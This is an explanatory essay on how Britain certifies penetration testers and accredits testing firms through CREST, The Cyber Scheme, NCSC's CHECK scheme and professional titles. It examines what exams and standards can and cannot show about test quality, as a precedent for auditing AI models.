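# Penetration tester certification as a precedent for auditing AI systems adversarially

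## What does a penetration tester do, and why is the work hard to certify?

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, within an agreed scope and time. It ends in a report of the weaknesses the tester found. Governments and companies buy these tests from specialist firms, whose staff use much the same tools as criminals. In *CHECK penetration testing*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on computer security, compares a test to a health check at the doctor's, where the patient wants to learn of a problem while it is still treatable.

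For about two decades, British bodies have examined individual testers and vetted the firms that employ them, because buyers could not easily tell a good tester from a bad one. The work these bodies assess depends heavily on judgement.

Britain's experience of certifying penetration testers is relevant to the newer job of alignment auditor. An alignment audit is an open-ended investigation of an AI model for harmful, deceptive or hidden tendencies. Like penetration testers, alignment auditors look for problems without knowing in advance where they are, and an audit that finds nothing may mean that the model is sound or that the auditor is poor.

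### One engagement, from scoping to report

Suppose a town council wants to have the website where residents pay council tax and claim benefits tested. In *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*, Knowles, Baron and McGarr divide such an engagement into three phases: negotiation, practical assessment and reporting. Their survey of the British market, a joint project of Lancaster University and the national standards body BSI, draws on interviews with 54 people, including 32 at testing providers and 15 at clients.

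The negotiation is mostly about scope. Under the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), which governs tests of public-sector systems, the firm and the customer must agree on the system to be tested, the threats it faces, the technologies it uses and the types of test. The council hands over its security procedures, a network plan and any recent vulnerability assessment. It may exclude a fragile component from testing, in which case the testers instead check its version and patch numbers against known weaknesses. The firm and the council also agree on a realistic number of days for the work.

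Testers then need permission, since breaking into a computer without it is a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Most providers in the BSI survey asked the client to sign a statement that it had the legal authority to have the systems tested, without asking for further proof. Problems often arose later, when testers found a mail server or other machine that belonged to a third party and had to stop work until the owner agreed.

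The practical phase begins with reconnaissance, in which the testers find out which machines respond, what software they run, and which pages and functions the website offers. Automated tools do much of this. The testers then judge which parts look weak and attack those.

On a site like the council's, much of the attack is checking whether one resident can see another's claim. The testers obtain accounts for each group of users and try to use one account to reach data that belongs to another. For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve practitioners, who named checking access rights as the most laborious part of testing web applications. Tools help little with this, because the right answer depends on who is supposed to see what in the particular organisation. When an attack opens a way further in, the testers start again from the new position if it is within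 scope.

When a system behaves suspiciously, the tester still has to confirm whether it has a weakness. An error message may point to a weakness, a filter working as intended, or an ordinary bug that no attacker could use. A tester who expected a refusal may get a page of data and be unable to tell whose it is. Testers can ask the client, but those Happe and Cito interviewed asked as few such questions as possible because the answers took time. The aim is a valid finding, meaning a reported weakness that others can confirm is real.

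Afterwards the testers remove whatever they left on the system and write the report. A CHECK report opens with a summary for non-technical readers, covering the overall state of the system and the worst damage the testers managed to do. It must also record the agreed scope, any sampling, and any restrictions the customer imposed. If a council puts half its network out of bounds, it learns nothing about that half from the test, even if the report lists few findings.

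### Scans, tests and red team exercises

Two other services can look like penetration testing from outside. A vulnerability scan uses automatic tools to check many machines for known weaknesses. When a person reviews the results, it is usually called a vulnerability assessment. A red team exercise is a longer simulated attack with a goal, such as reaching a particular server, and it also tests whether the defenders notice. Happe and Cito's interviewees described typical jobs as follows.

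| Service | Aim | People | Days | Covert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability assessment | Breadth: known weaknesses across many machines | 1 | 2–4 | Not typically |
| Penetration test | Depth: a thorough attack on a limited target, including weaknesses nobody has recorded | 1–2 | 5–10 | Optional |
| Red team exercise | A set goal, by any route the scope allows | 3–4 | 30 or more | Always |

The services differ greatly in labour, and presumably in price, but the boundaries between them are unclear. Even the twelve practitioners disagreed about where an assessment ends and a penetration test begins, partly because many tests start with a scan. In *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, the 2016 successor to the BSI survey, Knowles, Baron and McGarr asked how much manual review turns a scan into a test, or whether the tester must instead exploit a weakness. They found no settled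 answer. British public bodies also call one form of penetration test an "IT Health Check".

This vagueness hurts buyers. Several providers in the BSI survey said that by default they did not exploit the weaknesses they found, only reasoned about what an attacker could do with them. Others complained of competitors who sold a vulnerability assessment as a penetration test, and one client said the reports it received were often little more than a PDF of the output from Nessus, a commercial scanner. Clients often could not tell providers apart, even when the firms held official or industry approval. One said that "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert". Eighteen providers and five clients supported common definitions, though two other providers doubted that anyone could write workable ones.

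BSI publishes standards, which might bias a survey with its name on it toward finding a need for more of them. However, the interviewees did not uniformly support new standards, and they strongly opposed one for individual testers. The researchers left the technical part of testing alone because they knew the industry was hostile to uniform methods. Both sellers and buyers complained about muddled services, which makes the complaints easier to believe.

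### What a clean report is worth

With better labels, the council would know what it had bought, but not how well the testers had done the work. If they report no serious weakness, the site may be secure or they may have missed something, and the council cannot tell which from the report.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose half of all council websites have one serious weakness, which a strong tester finds nine times in ten and a weak tester three times in ten. Neither ever reports a weakness that isn't there.

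- Over 100 websites, the strong tester writes 55 clean reports: 50 for sound sites and 5 for sites where the weakness escaped notice. A clean report from this tester leaves a 9% chance that the site is vulnerable.
- The weak tester writes 85 clean reports, of which 35 are wrong. The chance that the site is vulnerable is then 41%.
- A council that cannot tell which tester it hired, and gives each even odds, is left with 29%. It should also conclude that it probably hired the weak one, since 85 of the 140 clean reports are that tester's.

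A report full of findings has a similar defect, because it doesn't show the test's coverage, meaning the share of the system's weaknesses that the test found. Eight findings are excellent if the system had nine weaknesses and poor if it had eighty, and nobody knows the total. Researchers can plant flaws in a target and count how many a tester misses, but an ordinary client has no such count. Waiting doesn't reliably provide one either, since a break-in may come years later by a route outside the test's scope, or never come because nobody tried.

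Some buyers may not mind a weak test. One provider in the BSI survey said that "clients are just looking for a tick in the box" and resent any problems a test finds. Providers have reasons to blame their customers, but several clients made a related charge against other clients. They said that public bodies needing a CHECK test to join a shared government network were deliberately narrowing the test's scope so that fewer problems would be recorded. This is hearsay, although two CHECK providers had heard it too. If it is true, weak testers can satisfy such customers, and the market alone will not separate good testers from weak ones.

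### Why a fixed procedure is not enough

The obvious remedy is to write down the steps of a good test and require every tester to follow them. A report that lists no vulnerabilities would then at least mean that the tester had carried out those steps.

Testers do use lists of this kind. The best known come from OWASP, a community project on web application security, which half of the 32 providers in the BSI survey mentioned. But every provider also described its method as its own, put together from several public sources, which one provider summed up as "whatever's available".

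Happe and Cito's interviews help explain why the work is hard to certify. Their twelve participants worked in and around Central Europe and had at least four years of experience in IT security, with an average of nine. All those who tested web applications went through a checklist, often with automatic tools, and also explored the application freely, following what they called intuition.

When asked to explain this intuition, the testers mostly described experience. They work out how the application ought to behave, then look for operations that might make it behave otherwise. Certain features, such as file uploads, draw their attention because they have seen developers get them wrong before. One former programmer looked for "the errors that I made back then". Others drew on earlier work for the same client, on hacking competitions, or on an attack they had read about that week. One tester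 could say only that there was "some organ that tingles if an operation looks fishy". They disagreed about whether people can learn this. One participant thought the best testers already thought this way in kindergarten, but the general view was that practice improves it.

None of this fits easily into a procedure. A checklist suits a narrow field such as web or mobile applications, but the interviewees thought connected devices were too diverse for a single list. Lists also go out of date, and several web testers said that attacks common ten years earlier had become rare because the frameworks developers now use block them by default. The remaining weaknesses tend to be in the logic of the individual application, such as the council's rules on who may see a benefit claim, and a general list cannot cover those.

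Checklists are still useful, and intuition does not deserve much trust. Testers get bored: one said that motivation dropped after three or four days on a web application, and a checklist catches some of what a bored tester skips. Happe and Cito also warn that experienced testers may keep finding weaknesses where they habitually look and never learn what they overlook elsewhere. Their study records what a dozen men said about their own work and did not measure whether free exploration finds more than a checklist does. Knowles and colleagues, reviewing the literature in 2016, found no empirical study of how effective penetration testing is in practice.

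A procedure can probably set a minimum standard for a penetration test. NCSC requires CHECK firms to test for "all obvious potential vulnerabilities" within the scope, which implies that there will be less obvious ones. To find those, *Penetration testing* (2016), the British government's guidance for teams that build public services, recommends adding exploratory testing. NCSC's *Service Provision Guidelines*, an older set of CHECK rules, says that the objectivity and repeatability of the results depend on the expertise and knowledge of the firm's staff. In *This kind of pen tester doesn't test pens*, New Zealand's privacy regulator advises buyers to look for a tester who follows OWASP, but adds that this doesn't show how well the tester does the work.

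### Certification, accreditation and licences

If the quality of a penetration test depends on the testers, a buyer needs an outside assessment of them. Three arrangements can provide one, and people confuse the three in everyday speech.

Certification is a statement by an outside body that a named person has shown a set level of skill, usually in an exam. Penetration testing exams are often practical, with candidates attacking prepared machines within a time limit. Accreditation is a statement by an outside body that a firm meets set requirements for staff, methods, security and reporting. A licence is legal permission required to sell the service, as with doctors. Some of the people Knowles and colleagues interviewed for BSI wanted a body like a medical regulator, with the power to revoke a tester's right to practise. Support came mainly from managers, while working testers feared that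 such a power would one day be used to restrict security research.

Four names recur in the British debate:

- **CHECK** is the scheme under which NCSC approves firms to test the systems of government departments, other public bodies and critical infrastructure. The BSI survey, which appeared between 2014 and 2016, put its age at over a decade, so it must have started by about 2005.
- **CREST**, originally the Council of Registered Ethical Security Testers, is a not-for-profit membership body that certifies testers and accredits firms, over 500 of them according to CREST's *Our Vision*. It dates its own founding to 2006. A profile of its then president, Ian Glover, in Computer Weekly's *The Security Interviews* has late 2008, but CREST's own date is the safer one.
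- **The Cyber Scheme** is an examining body, established in 2013, whose exams testers can take to qualify for CHECK work. The Cyber Scheme (2023) speaks of "accrediting" testers, although what it does for them is certification.
- **The OSCP**, or Offensive Security Certified Professional, is a certificate from an American training company, which candidates earn in a practical exam. It sits outside the British schemes, and the BSI survey found that British recruiters gave more weight to the domestic qualifications.

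Glover told Computer Weekly that the market before CREST was "a bit like the Wild West", in which buyers did not know whom they were buying from and could do nothing when a job went wrong. Glover had an interest in promoting CREST, but clients in the BSI survey described much the same difficulty several years after it was founded.

An approval also covers only what the approving body examined. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) says that NCSC has not assessed any CHECK firm's ability to investigate specialist technology such as industrial control systems, and that buyers should verify firms' claims to that ability themselves. Turner reports in *NCSC Shares Advice on How to Really Challenge Pen Testers* that NCSC also warns that testers without industrial experience could miss weaknesses specific to those systems.

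For the council, a certificate is useful only if people who hold it find more vulnerabilities on real jobs than people who do not. Predictive validity is how closely a score or credential tracks later performance. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, where 0 means the certificate carries no information about how a tester will do and 1 means it predicts performance exactly.

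## How does a person earn the certificate?

A council that hires a certified tester relies largely on an exam result. In Britain the exam probably came from CREST, which Knowles and colleagues described in 2016 as the predominant industry body for tester qualifications. CREST examines testers at three levels: Practitioner, Registered and Certified. The Certified exam has one version for infrastructure (networks, servers and operating systems) and another for web applications. The table gives CREST's current exam formats, with the infrastructure version of the Certified exam in the last column.

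| | Practitioner (CPSA) | Registered (CRT) | Certified (CCT INF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 120 multiple-choice questions | Practical | Multiple choice, written scenario, practical |
| Length | 2 hours | 2.5 hours | 1 hour, 2 hours and 3 hours |
| Marking | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, except the scenario |
| Pass mark | 60% | 60% in infrastructure and 60% in web applications | Two-thirds in each part |
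| Experience a pass should indicate | 2 years | 3 years or more | 5–6 years or more |
| Validity | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |

### The CREST ladder

Candidates for CREST's Practitioner certificate don't have to attack any systems. They answer 120 multiple-choice questions, and one of CREST's sample questions is how many addresses a network of a certain size contains. The sample questions have five options each, and CREST doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. A candidate who knows 60 of the answers and guesses the rest will get about 12 of the guesses right, for a total of about 72, which is the pass mark. CREST nevertheless describes successful candidates as qualified for hands-on testing roles.

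The Registered exam is the first in which candidates attack machines. They sit in a test centre at a computer running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with attack tools. They have no internet access but may upload their own notes and files beforehand. They have to find machines on a network, exploit weaknesses that a scanner would typically detect, break out of a locked-down desktop, and reroute traffic to reach a machine they couldn't otherwise contact. A separate part covers simple web applications. To prove they succeeded, candidates usually type in a "trophy", a short piece of text hidden on the target.

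The Certified practical works in much the same way but covers a wider syllabus. Unlike the other levels, this one also has a written scenario, in which candidates write long answers about scoping a job, assessing the risk of their findings and reporting them. CREST's assessors mark these answers by hand, and no other part of the exams, at any level, is marked by a person.

The years of experience in the table are CREST's estimate of the experience a pass represents, not an entry condition. Registered candidates need a valid Practitioner pass, but anyone can book the Certified exam. The 2016 study gave the expected experience as 2,500, 6,000 and 10,000 hours, or 1.4, 3.4 and 5.7 years at about 1,750 working hours a year. The expectation has since risen slightly at the lowest level and barely changed at the higher levels.

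The exam itself has changed more. Until 2024, Certified candidates took the practical in a hotel, where they used their own laptops and tools and an assessor checked the set-up. Now they use CREST's machine in an ordinary test centre, with a non-technical invigilator in the room. The whole exam takes six hours instead of nine, although CREST says it covers more skills. The written scenario no longer includes any practical testing.

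According to AWS's *Expanding global access to cybersecurity exams with CirrusHQ and CREST*, CREST's practical exams used to run once a month in three countries and now run daily at more than 1,000 centres in more than 80 countries. AWS supplied the computing platform and was advertising it, but CREST's own pages also mention the thousand centres.

### Other exams

The Cyber Scheme's exams for the two levels that matter in CHECK are Cyber Scheme Team Member (CSTM) and Cyber Scheme Team Leader (CSTL). According to The Cyber Scheme's *Becoming a CHECK Provider*, NCSC accepts them as equivalent to CREST's Registered and Certified exams, although the formats differ. This equivalence is an official ruling, and The Cyber Scheme offers no results from people who sat both organisations' exams.

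The OSCP exam is much longer than any of these. Candidates attack machines in a virtual lab for about a day and then write a report of what they did, so examiners can see some of the method as well as the result. Testers and clients told Knowles and colleagues that the OSCP was becoming more popular with British recruiters because the lab exam was rigorous.

CREST has let OSCP holders convert their certificate, but only to its middle level, Registered. In 2016 they had to pay a fee and pass a further written exam within six months, and a Registered certificate earned this way did not count towards CHECK. By 2024 the written exam was the ordinary Practitioner exam, as Scharf describes from experience in *I passed the CREST CPSA*.

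The exam for the Certified Ethical Hacker, a certificate from the American body EC-Council, was entirely multiple choice when Knowles and colleagues reviewed it. They placed the certificate towards the bottom of the entry level, yet it appeared often in British job advertisements, and some British academic courses had adopted it. Recruiters evidently didn't insist on a practical exam, or didn't know this certificate lacked one.

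### What a timed exam samples

The sample questions for CREST's Registered exam give a good idea of what a practical exam measures. In one, worth five marks, the candidate must exploit the machine at a given network address and copy the trophy from a file. In another, worth ten, the candidate must find a named file on a restricted desktop. The exam has 160 marks in 150 minutes. At that pace, a candidate has less than five minutes for the first task and less than ten for the second. The Certified practical runs at nearly the same pace, with 180 marks in 180 minutes.

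Speed of this kind is worth measuring because a real test contains many routine steps, and a tester who is slow at them will run out of time before reaching anything difficult. The examiners also know exactly what a candidate missed, because they planted the weaknesses.

But these are mostly known weaknesses. CREST says it expects candidates at Registered level to find "known vulnerabilities", and its web applications are simple, with generic flaws. The syllabus includes flaws in an application's logic, but the web part carries 60 of the 160 marks, or a little under an hour at the average pace. That leaves little time for the slow work of checking access rights.

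The wording of the questions is a bigger limitation. A candidate told to exploit a machine knows it is vulnerable, whereas a tester on a real job may spend a day on something suspicious that turns out to be harmless. Deciding when to abandon a line of attack is a large part of the skill, and it is hard to examine when candidates know that every question has an answer. None of the published sample questions presents a secure machine that the candidate must correctly leave alone. Automatic marking pushes examiners toward vulnerable machines because it works best with one right answer, fixed in advance. Fixed answers can also leak, as CREST has found.

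On a live system, knowing when to stop also means recognising that the next command might crash something like the payroll system. Each Certified candidate attacks a private copy of the exam network, so a crash there harms no client. Under NCSC's rules for CHECK tests, which are written for systems that people depend on, testers must use all reasonable endeavours to minimise accidental damage, discuss any additional tools with the customer before using them, and keep reviewing their strategy during the test.

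Some experienced testers doubt that the practical exam measures much beyond speed. In iTnews' *Inside Australia's CREST proposal*, Adam Boileau, a tester and board member of CREST New Zealand, said that the technical level of the old Certified exam was "not that high". Boileau thought it really tested whether people could work under time pressure without the internet. Boileau had failed the exam, so this criticism calls for some caution, but a CREST board member had little to gain from making it. The exam has since changed, though candidates still have to work quickly in an unfamiliar room.

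CREST acknowledges in *Top Tips CCT Practical exam* (2024) that the practical evaluates candidates' skills "albeit in an artificial environment and within specified time constraints". Elsewhere it notes that a pass "merely demonstrates technical competence" and does not replace the other requirements for CHECK work.

Dealing with clients is the hardest part of the job to include in an exam. The Certified scenario covers scoping and reporting on paper, so candidates don't face a client who disagrees with them. If a customer asks for an unsuitable test, the CHECK rules require the firm to explain the problem and propose an alternative. If the customer insists, the firm must record its advice and the customer's decision in the report. A candidate who knows this rule may still give in to a paying customer.

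Some evidence suggests that passing the exam did not guarantee good reports. Cradduck (2025), in *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*, writes that NCSC's reviews found too many reports that were still "tool output dumps". Exam-qualified team leaders were responsible for those reports. Cradduck, who works for a testing firm, gives no figures, so the scale of the problem is unclear.

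### Professional titles

The UK Cyber Security Council, a chartered body that keeps a register of cyber security professionals, awards titles meant to cover more than technical skill. Its Security Testing specialism has three: Practitioner, Principal and Chartered. In April 2026 the Council also opened an Associate title for people seeking their first job in the field (Salivio, 2026, *UK cyber council launches title for first-time entrants*). The Council licenses other organisations to assess applicants, and in security testing these are CREST and The Cyber Scheme.

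The exam names don't match the titles. Someone who wants the Practitioner title needs CREST's Registered exam or an approved equivalent, and CREST's own Practitioner exam is not enough. Principal and Chartered applicants both need the Certified exam, so only their records distinguish them. CREST expects a Chartered applicant to show significant experience of leading tests, for example by having renewed a CHECK team leader qualification at least once. According to The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications*, the Principal title generally suits team leaders with less than three years' experience, and Chartered those with more than five.

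Passing the exam covers only the technical part of the application, which the Council calls Competence A. Applicants must also write accounts of their work to show other competences, including communication with clients, and submit a recommendation from their employer and a declaration. The Cyber Scheme's *Contextualisation Security Testing* (2023) requires thorough knowledge of at least 80% of the competences and an acceptable level in the rest. CREST charges its members £560 and everyone else £800, before tax.

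The Cyber Scheme's *Completed application form* (2024) is a model application that the examiners published to help people apply for the Principal title. It mostly covers what the exams leave out. The applicant describes scoping calls with chief executives who have no technical background, and a client whose systems were so locked down that the usual tools would not run. When testing factory equipment that might break if it received unexpected data, the applicant first listens to the network to learn what normal traffic looks like, and only then probes a few low-risk machines with the owners' agreement. This account is good evidence of restraint if it is true.

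The form also shows how hard it is to check written evidence. Its first answer begins with a government agency that wants two cloud environments reviewed. Halfway through, the job becomes a test of production lines, and by the end it is a cloud review again. The answer seems to mix two engagements, though The Cyber Scheme labels the document "a perfect example". It may be a composite written for teaching, but an assessor should notice this inconsistency in a real application.

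According to The Cyber Scheme, the form is followed by either an interview with a peer or a written independent attestation. An interview might expose a muddled or borrowed account. In 2024, when CREST became an assessor for these titles, it announced a method it had piloted that "no longer requires an interview for most applicants". Attestation relies on the employer, which knows the applicant's work better than any examiner could. But the employer also has a commercial interest, because a firm can't carry out CHECK tests without a qualified team leader. An organisation that attests for a candidate must have signed a code of conduct or ethics, which gives some protection.

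A computer marks technical skills to a fixed standard. Judgement and dealing with clients are harder to assess, and the evidence for them comes mainly from the applicant's own account and what an employer says.

### The CHECK deadlines

NCSC made the titles compulsory for CHECK in November 2024, when it revised the scheme's standard and removed the reference to approved exams. Team leaders had until 31 March 2025 to obtain at least the Principal title. Team members already registered in December 2024 had until 31 March 2026 to become Practitioners, and newcomers needed the title before they could join. Anyone who missed their deadline would be ineligible for CHECK work until they had the title.

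The deadlines appear to have held. *A buyers guide to CHECK in 2025*, published in September 2025 by Pen Test Partners, the testing firm where Cradduck works, described titles as "now mandatory". CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing* still gives both original dates, and CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)* lists the titles as a requirement for leaders and members. None of these sources gives the number of testers who lost their place.

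Public money made the change easier. The UK Cyber Security Council's *Trustee Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* (2025) covers the twelve months up to the team leaders' deadline. In that year the Council approved 386 people for its register across all specialisms, up from 231 the year before, and NCSC sponsorship helped 196 people pay for registration. The funding described in CREST's guidance was only for people with a team leader qualification, so many of the 196 were probably CHECK team leaders.

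NCSC still requires an exam for every Security Testing title. The leader accountable for a CHECK test must have qualified in the relevant discipline, so someone who passed only the web application exam can't lead an infrastructure test.

### Keeping up with new attacks

The people Knowles and colleagues interviewed opposed a new standard for individual testers partly because techniques and skills change too quickly for a written document to stay current. They were content with the existing exams, although these are also based on written documents.

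CREST's syllabus suggests that the worry was justified. The Certified exam added cloud services, macOS and containers (which package software to run in isolation) in its 2024 revision, although Docker, the best-known container software, first appeared in 2013. The syllabus also still includes Finger and the Berkeley R services, network tools from the early decades of Unix. Testers do find these on old systems, so there is a case for keeping them. But adding a topic to a syllabus is easier than deciding that nobody needs it any more, and candidates still have three hours.

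The schemes address this problem with continuing professional development and repeat exams. Under the UK Cyber Security Council's *CPD Policy* (2023), everyone on the register must do at least 25 hours of development a year. The licensed bodies first audit the records of 20% of their registrants. The share falls to 10%, and later to 5%, if everyone audited has done the hours and the activities were relevant to them. People who persistently fail to comply risk removal from the register.

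Twenty-five hours a year is about three working days, which is little in a trade where people read about new attacks every week. The audits also check time spent, and a tester could pass them without learning much. The Council seems to see this weakness, since it planned a full review of the development rules for 2025–26. CREST still describes those rules as under development.

Repeat exams are a stronger safeguard because the tester has to perform again. In June 2025 the UK Cyber Security Council sent out a letter, *UK CSC update on UK CSC Professional Registration and Re-Validation Requirements*, after queries about how often testers had to renew. Anyone with a Security Testing title at Practitioner level or above must also hold a valid technical certificate, which must be renewed every three years.

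Five months later, however, Cradduck was telling testers that anyone whose exam pass was valid on the day they applied was covered for the next three years, even if the pass expired in that time. The Council's letter has more authority, and Cradduck admitted that there was "still some grey area". But the difference matters because, on Cradduck's reading, a tester could apply for a title in the last week of a three-year pass and go almost six years between exams.

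Even under the stricter rule, testers only have to keep up with the syllabus. An exam every three years cannot check whether they still read about attacks too new for the syllabus to cover.

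## What must the firm show, and who insists on it?

NCSC admits firms to the CHECK scheme, and a tester with a professional title can do CHECK work only as a registered member of an approved firm's team. When the council hires a CHECK firm, it therefore relies on NCSC's assessment of the firm as well as the testers' exam results.

NCSC sets its requirements for firms in the Assured CHECK Scheme Standard, which has 54 numbered paragraphs in three parts covering the company, the testing method and the report. The November 2024 edition introduced the titles. NCSC reviews the text every autumn for publication the following February, so details may have changed since.

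### Getting into CHECK

Membership is free, but NCSC takes applications only periodically, and an invited firm has four weeks to apply. According to The Cyber Scheme, a firm needs three things:

- a Cyber Essentials Plus certificate, a government-backed check of basic security controls, for all systems that hold customer data
- at least one qualified team leader
- two recent test reports written by a proposed team leader.

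The two reports are the only samples of real work on that list. NCSC can use them to judge whether the leader explains evidence clearly and gives sensible advice, but not to find out what the leader missed, because it has not tested the same systems. A firm will also presumably send two of its better reports.

NCSC also makes basic background checks. It looks for convictions for offences such as fraud or tax evasion that could bar a firm from government contracts, and it consults a commercial credit rating, although a poor rating doesn't necessarily exclude the firm. NCSC tells buyers that these checks describe the firm only at the time they were made, and that CHECK membership doesn't guarantee that hiring the firm is free of security risk.

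### The people who answer for the work

Each firm must name people to fill three roles. The Service Owner runs the business side, which includes dealing with NCSC, keeping the register of testers up to date, seeking customers' feedback and filing an annual management report. The Technical Lead is responsible for the technical quality of the service and for training. A CHECK Team Leader oversees each test.

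NCSC normally expects the Technical Lead to be an experienced penetration tester but does not require it. The Technical Lead does not have to read every report, provided the firm has a process for checking reports and follows it. A Technical Lead who is not a tester is still accountable for quality but may be unable to tell whether a difficult finding is right.

NCSC is stricter about team leaders. They must have a record of satisfactory work with customers and be permanent employees who work for no other CHECK firm. The employment rule is probably meant to stop a few well-qualified people from lending their names to many firms, but an earlier paragraph of the standard seems to contradict it by allowing subcontractors as leaders.

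One leader, the Primary CHECK Team Leader, answers for the whole engagement, including the team's behaviour and advice, and must be reachable throughout the test. NCSC's older Service Provision Guidelines required the leader to be on site for all of the testing. The newer rule suits remote work, but it gives junior testers less supervision, and a leader could cover several jobs at once.

Everyone on the team must hold at least Security Check (SC) clearance, which involves government vetting. The NCSC doesn't sponsor every clearance and leaves customers to confirm that a tester's clearance is valid. Vetting matters because these people learn how to break into government systems, but it doesn't measure how well they test.

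### Scope, method and scanners

At the scoping meeting, the firm must meet the people who own the risks and the technical staff who know the system. A team leader then has to work out what testing would give a full picture. NCSC expects the discussion to cover the components the customer has least confidence in. For the council, that might be a benefit claims module that nobody has updated in years.

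The firm then writes a test strategy, typically based on three kinds of attacker. An outsider tries to reach a machine and obtain a login. Someone who already has an account tries to gain extra privileges and avoid detection. An intruder who controls one machine tries to move on to others. The older guidelines also listed attempts to disrupt a service, but the 2024 edition omits them.

NCSC sets minimum steps for the two main types of test:

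| Infrastructure test | Web application test |
|---|---|
| Map the devices on the network | List the addresses at which the application accepts requests |
| Find open ports and identify the services behind them | Check for the ten most serious web risks on OWASP's list |
| Assess vulnerabilities | Assess vulnerabilities |
| Exploit them | Exploit them |
| Continue as a real attacker would, for example by gaining privileges or moving to other machines | Continue as a real attacker would |
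| Test trust relationships between networks with different security rules | Repeat tests with different user roles |

These steps require a CHECK firm to exploit weaknesses, which several providers in the BSI survey did not do by default. The steps give much less guidance on how to do the work well. NCSC discloses in a footnote that it based most of its definitions of the steps on text from a language model, Perplexity's pplx-7b-online. The definitions are serviceable, but an assessor couldn't use them to tell a careful port scan from a careless one.

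Some of the other requirements are impossible to meet in full. Testers must test each major component against each threat and each mode of attack associated with that threat. If the council's system has ten major components and the firm identifies three threats with six modes of attack each, there are 180 combinations to test, and a tester with one 40-hour week would have about 13 minutes for each. NCSC deals with this by telling firms to prioritise the areas of greatest risk, which leaves the choice to the tester's judgement.

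In its older guidelines, NCSC told firms that they "shall" use automatic tools such as password crackers and network discovery tools where relevant, to maximise coverage. Under the 2024 standard they "may" use them, and NCSC warns that heavy reliance on tools without enough interpretation will not meet the standard. It doesn't define "heavy" or "enough", so a reviewer has to decide from the report. The warning evidently did not prevent the tool output dumps that Cradduck described, which came from firms inside the scheme.

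### The report and NCSC's copy

Testers must confirm that a weakness exists whenever possible, identify the machines affected, and describe the damage it could do to the customer. They rate each weakness as high, medium, low or informational, based on its technical severity, its effect on the customer and any defences already in place. NCSC also requires a solution for each weakness, and an alternative when the customer can't apply the full solution within a reasonable time.

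Recommendations must not favour any vendor's products. NCSC's older guidelines also required a firm to declare any commercial interest in the system under test before signing the contract, and to disclose in the report any interest in a product it recommended. The 2024 standard contains no such duty, although firms also sign a separate agreement with NCSC that may cover it.

Every CHECK firm's contract with its customer must allow the firm to give NCSC a copy of its test report. For systems classified below SECRET, the firm uploads the report to an NCSC portal. For SECRET systems and above, the customer keeps the report and shows it to NCSC on request.

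NCSC acknowledges that some customers dislike it collecting the reports. It says that it samples them to check the firms' work, and that its data scientists search them for weaknesses common across government and critical infrastructure. NCSC anonymises the results of that research and promises never to use the reports to "name and shame" an organisation.

NCSC shares the results of the quality checks only with the firm, and has a good reason to, since firms may cooperate more readily with a private review. But the council, as the buyer, can see only that a firm is still a member, not whether its recent reports impressed the reviewers or barely passed.

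NCSC could also learn something about individual testers from the collection. Each report names its author and the Primary CHECK Team Leader, and many of the reports must cover broadly similar systems. If some leaders regularly found far fewer serious weaknesses than others on comparable council networks, that would be a useful but rough sign of poor work. NCSC does not mention making such comparisons.

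Under the older guidelines, NCSC audited firms by attending selected test sessions as well as reviewing selected reports, and it asked for five working days' notice of each job. An observer can notice a tester passing over an odd response from a server, which a reader of the report would never learn about. The 2024 standard doesn't mention attending tests. According to Cradduck, however, NCSC has increased the number and frequency of its report reviews, and a Primary CHECK Team Leader whose reports fall short could lose CHECK status.

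### Which clauses concern the findings?

Paragraphs 3 to 54 of the standard contain the requirements and a little background. Another reader might sort a few paragraphs under different subjects, but the overall proportions would probably stay about the same.

| Subject | Paragraphs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The firm, its staff and their conduct | 12 | Clearance, named roles, avoiding damage, removing leftover files |
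| Process | 33 | Scoping, minimum steps, contents of the report |
| Quality of the findings | 5 | Testing for all obvious weaknesses, confirming weaknesses, interpreting tool output |
| Background | 2 | The role of the UK Cyber Security Council |

Four of the five paragraphs concern weaknesses the testers have reported: whether they are real, whether their severity is rated correctly, whether the advice is sound, and whether someone has interpreted the scanner's output. A reviewer can check most of this from the report.

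Only the duty to test for "all obvious potential vulnerabilities" deals directly with weaknesses the testers might miss, and it is the hardest duty to enforce. If a firm overlooks an obvious weakness, its report won't mention it, and NCSC can tell only if the report contains other signs, such as evidence that the testers never examined a particular machine. The standard doesn't set a minimum share of weaknesses that a firm must find.

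The process clauses may still improve the findings indirectly. A test with a realistic number of days, a full network plan and accounts for each type of user should find more than a rushed test without the plan or accounts. NCSC can require these things because the firm and customer can agree on them in advance.

### Accreditation by CREST and The Cyber Scheme

CREST's accreditation is for the wider market, including private companies with no connection to government. CREST examines a firm's operating procedures, staff vetting and training, testing methods and protection of clients' data. The evidence is mostly documents, such as policies, written methods and descriptions of how the firm checks its own work. Firms renew their membership annually and go through a full reassessment every three years.

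CREST's subjects overlap heavily with those of CHECK, but CREST and NCSC have different powers over the firm afterwards. CREST does not routinely receive every member's reports, so it sees far less finished work than NCSC does. It relies more on client complaints and on a code of conduct that firms must sign. It can investigate a complaint and, in a serious case, end a firm's membership.

A complaints procedure works well for problems the client will notice, such as a tester taking down a server, missing a deadline or leaving passwords in a report. A client is much less likely to notice a missed weakness, and so has nothing to complain about unless an attacker later finds it. Even then, the client would have to show that the weakness was in scope and that a competent tester would have found it.

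CREST accredits the firm as a whole, which doesn't in itself oblige the firm to put certified testers on every ordinary job, so a buyer who wants them has to ask for them specifically. CHECK avoids this problem by requiring every member of a CHECK team to be registered with NCSC.

In April 2026 The Cyber Scheme entered the same market with its Accredited Company Programme, open to firms of all sizes. The programme assesses the professional competence of a firm's workforce and ties the result to the standards of the UK Cyber Security Council (Salivio, *Cyber Scheme launches company accreditation programme*, 2026). The Cyber Scheme says in *Accredited for excellence* (2026) that the aim is to "link proven individual competence to organisational credibility".

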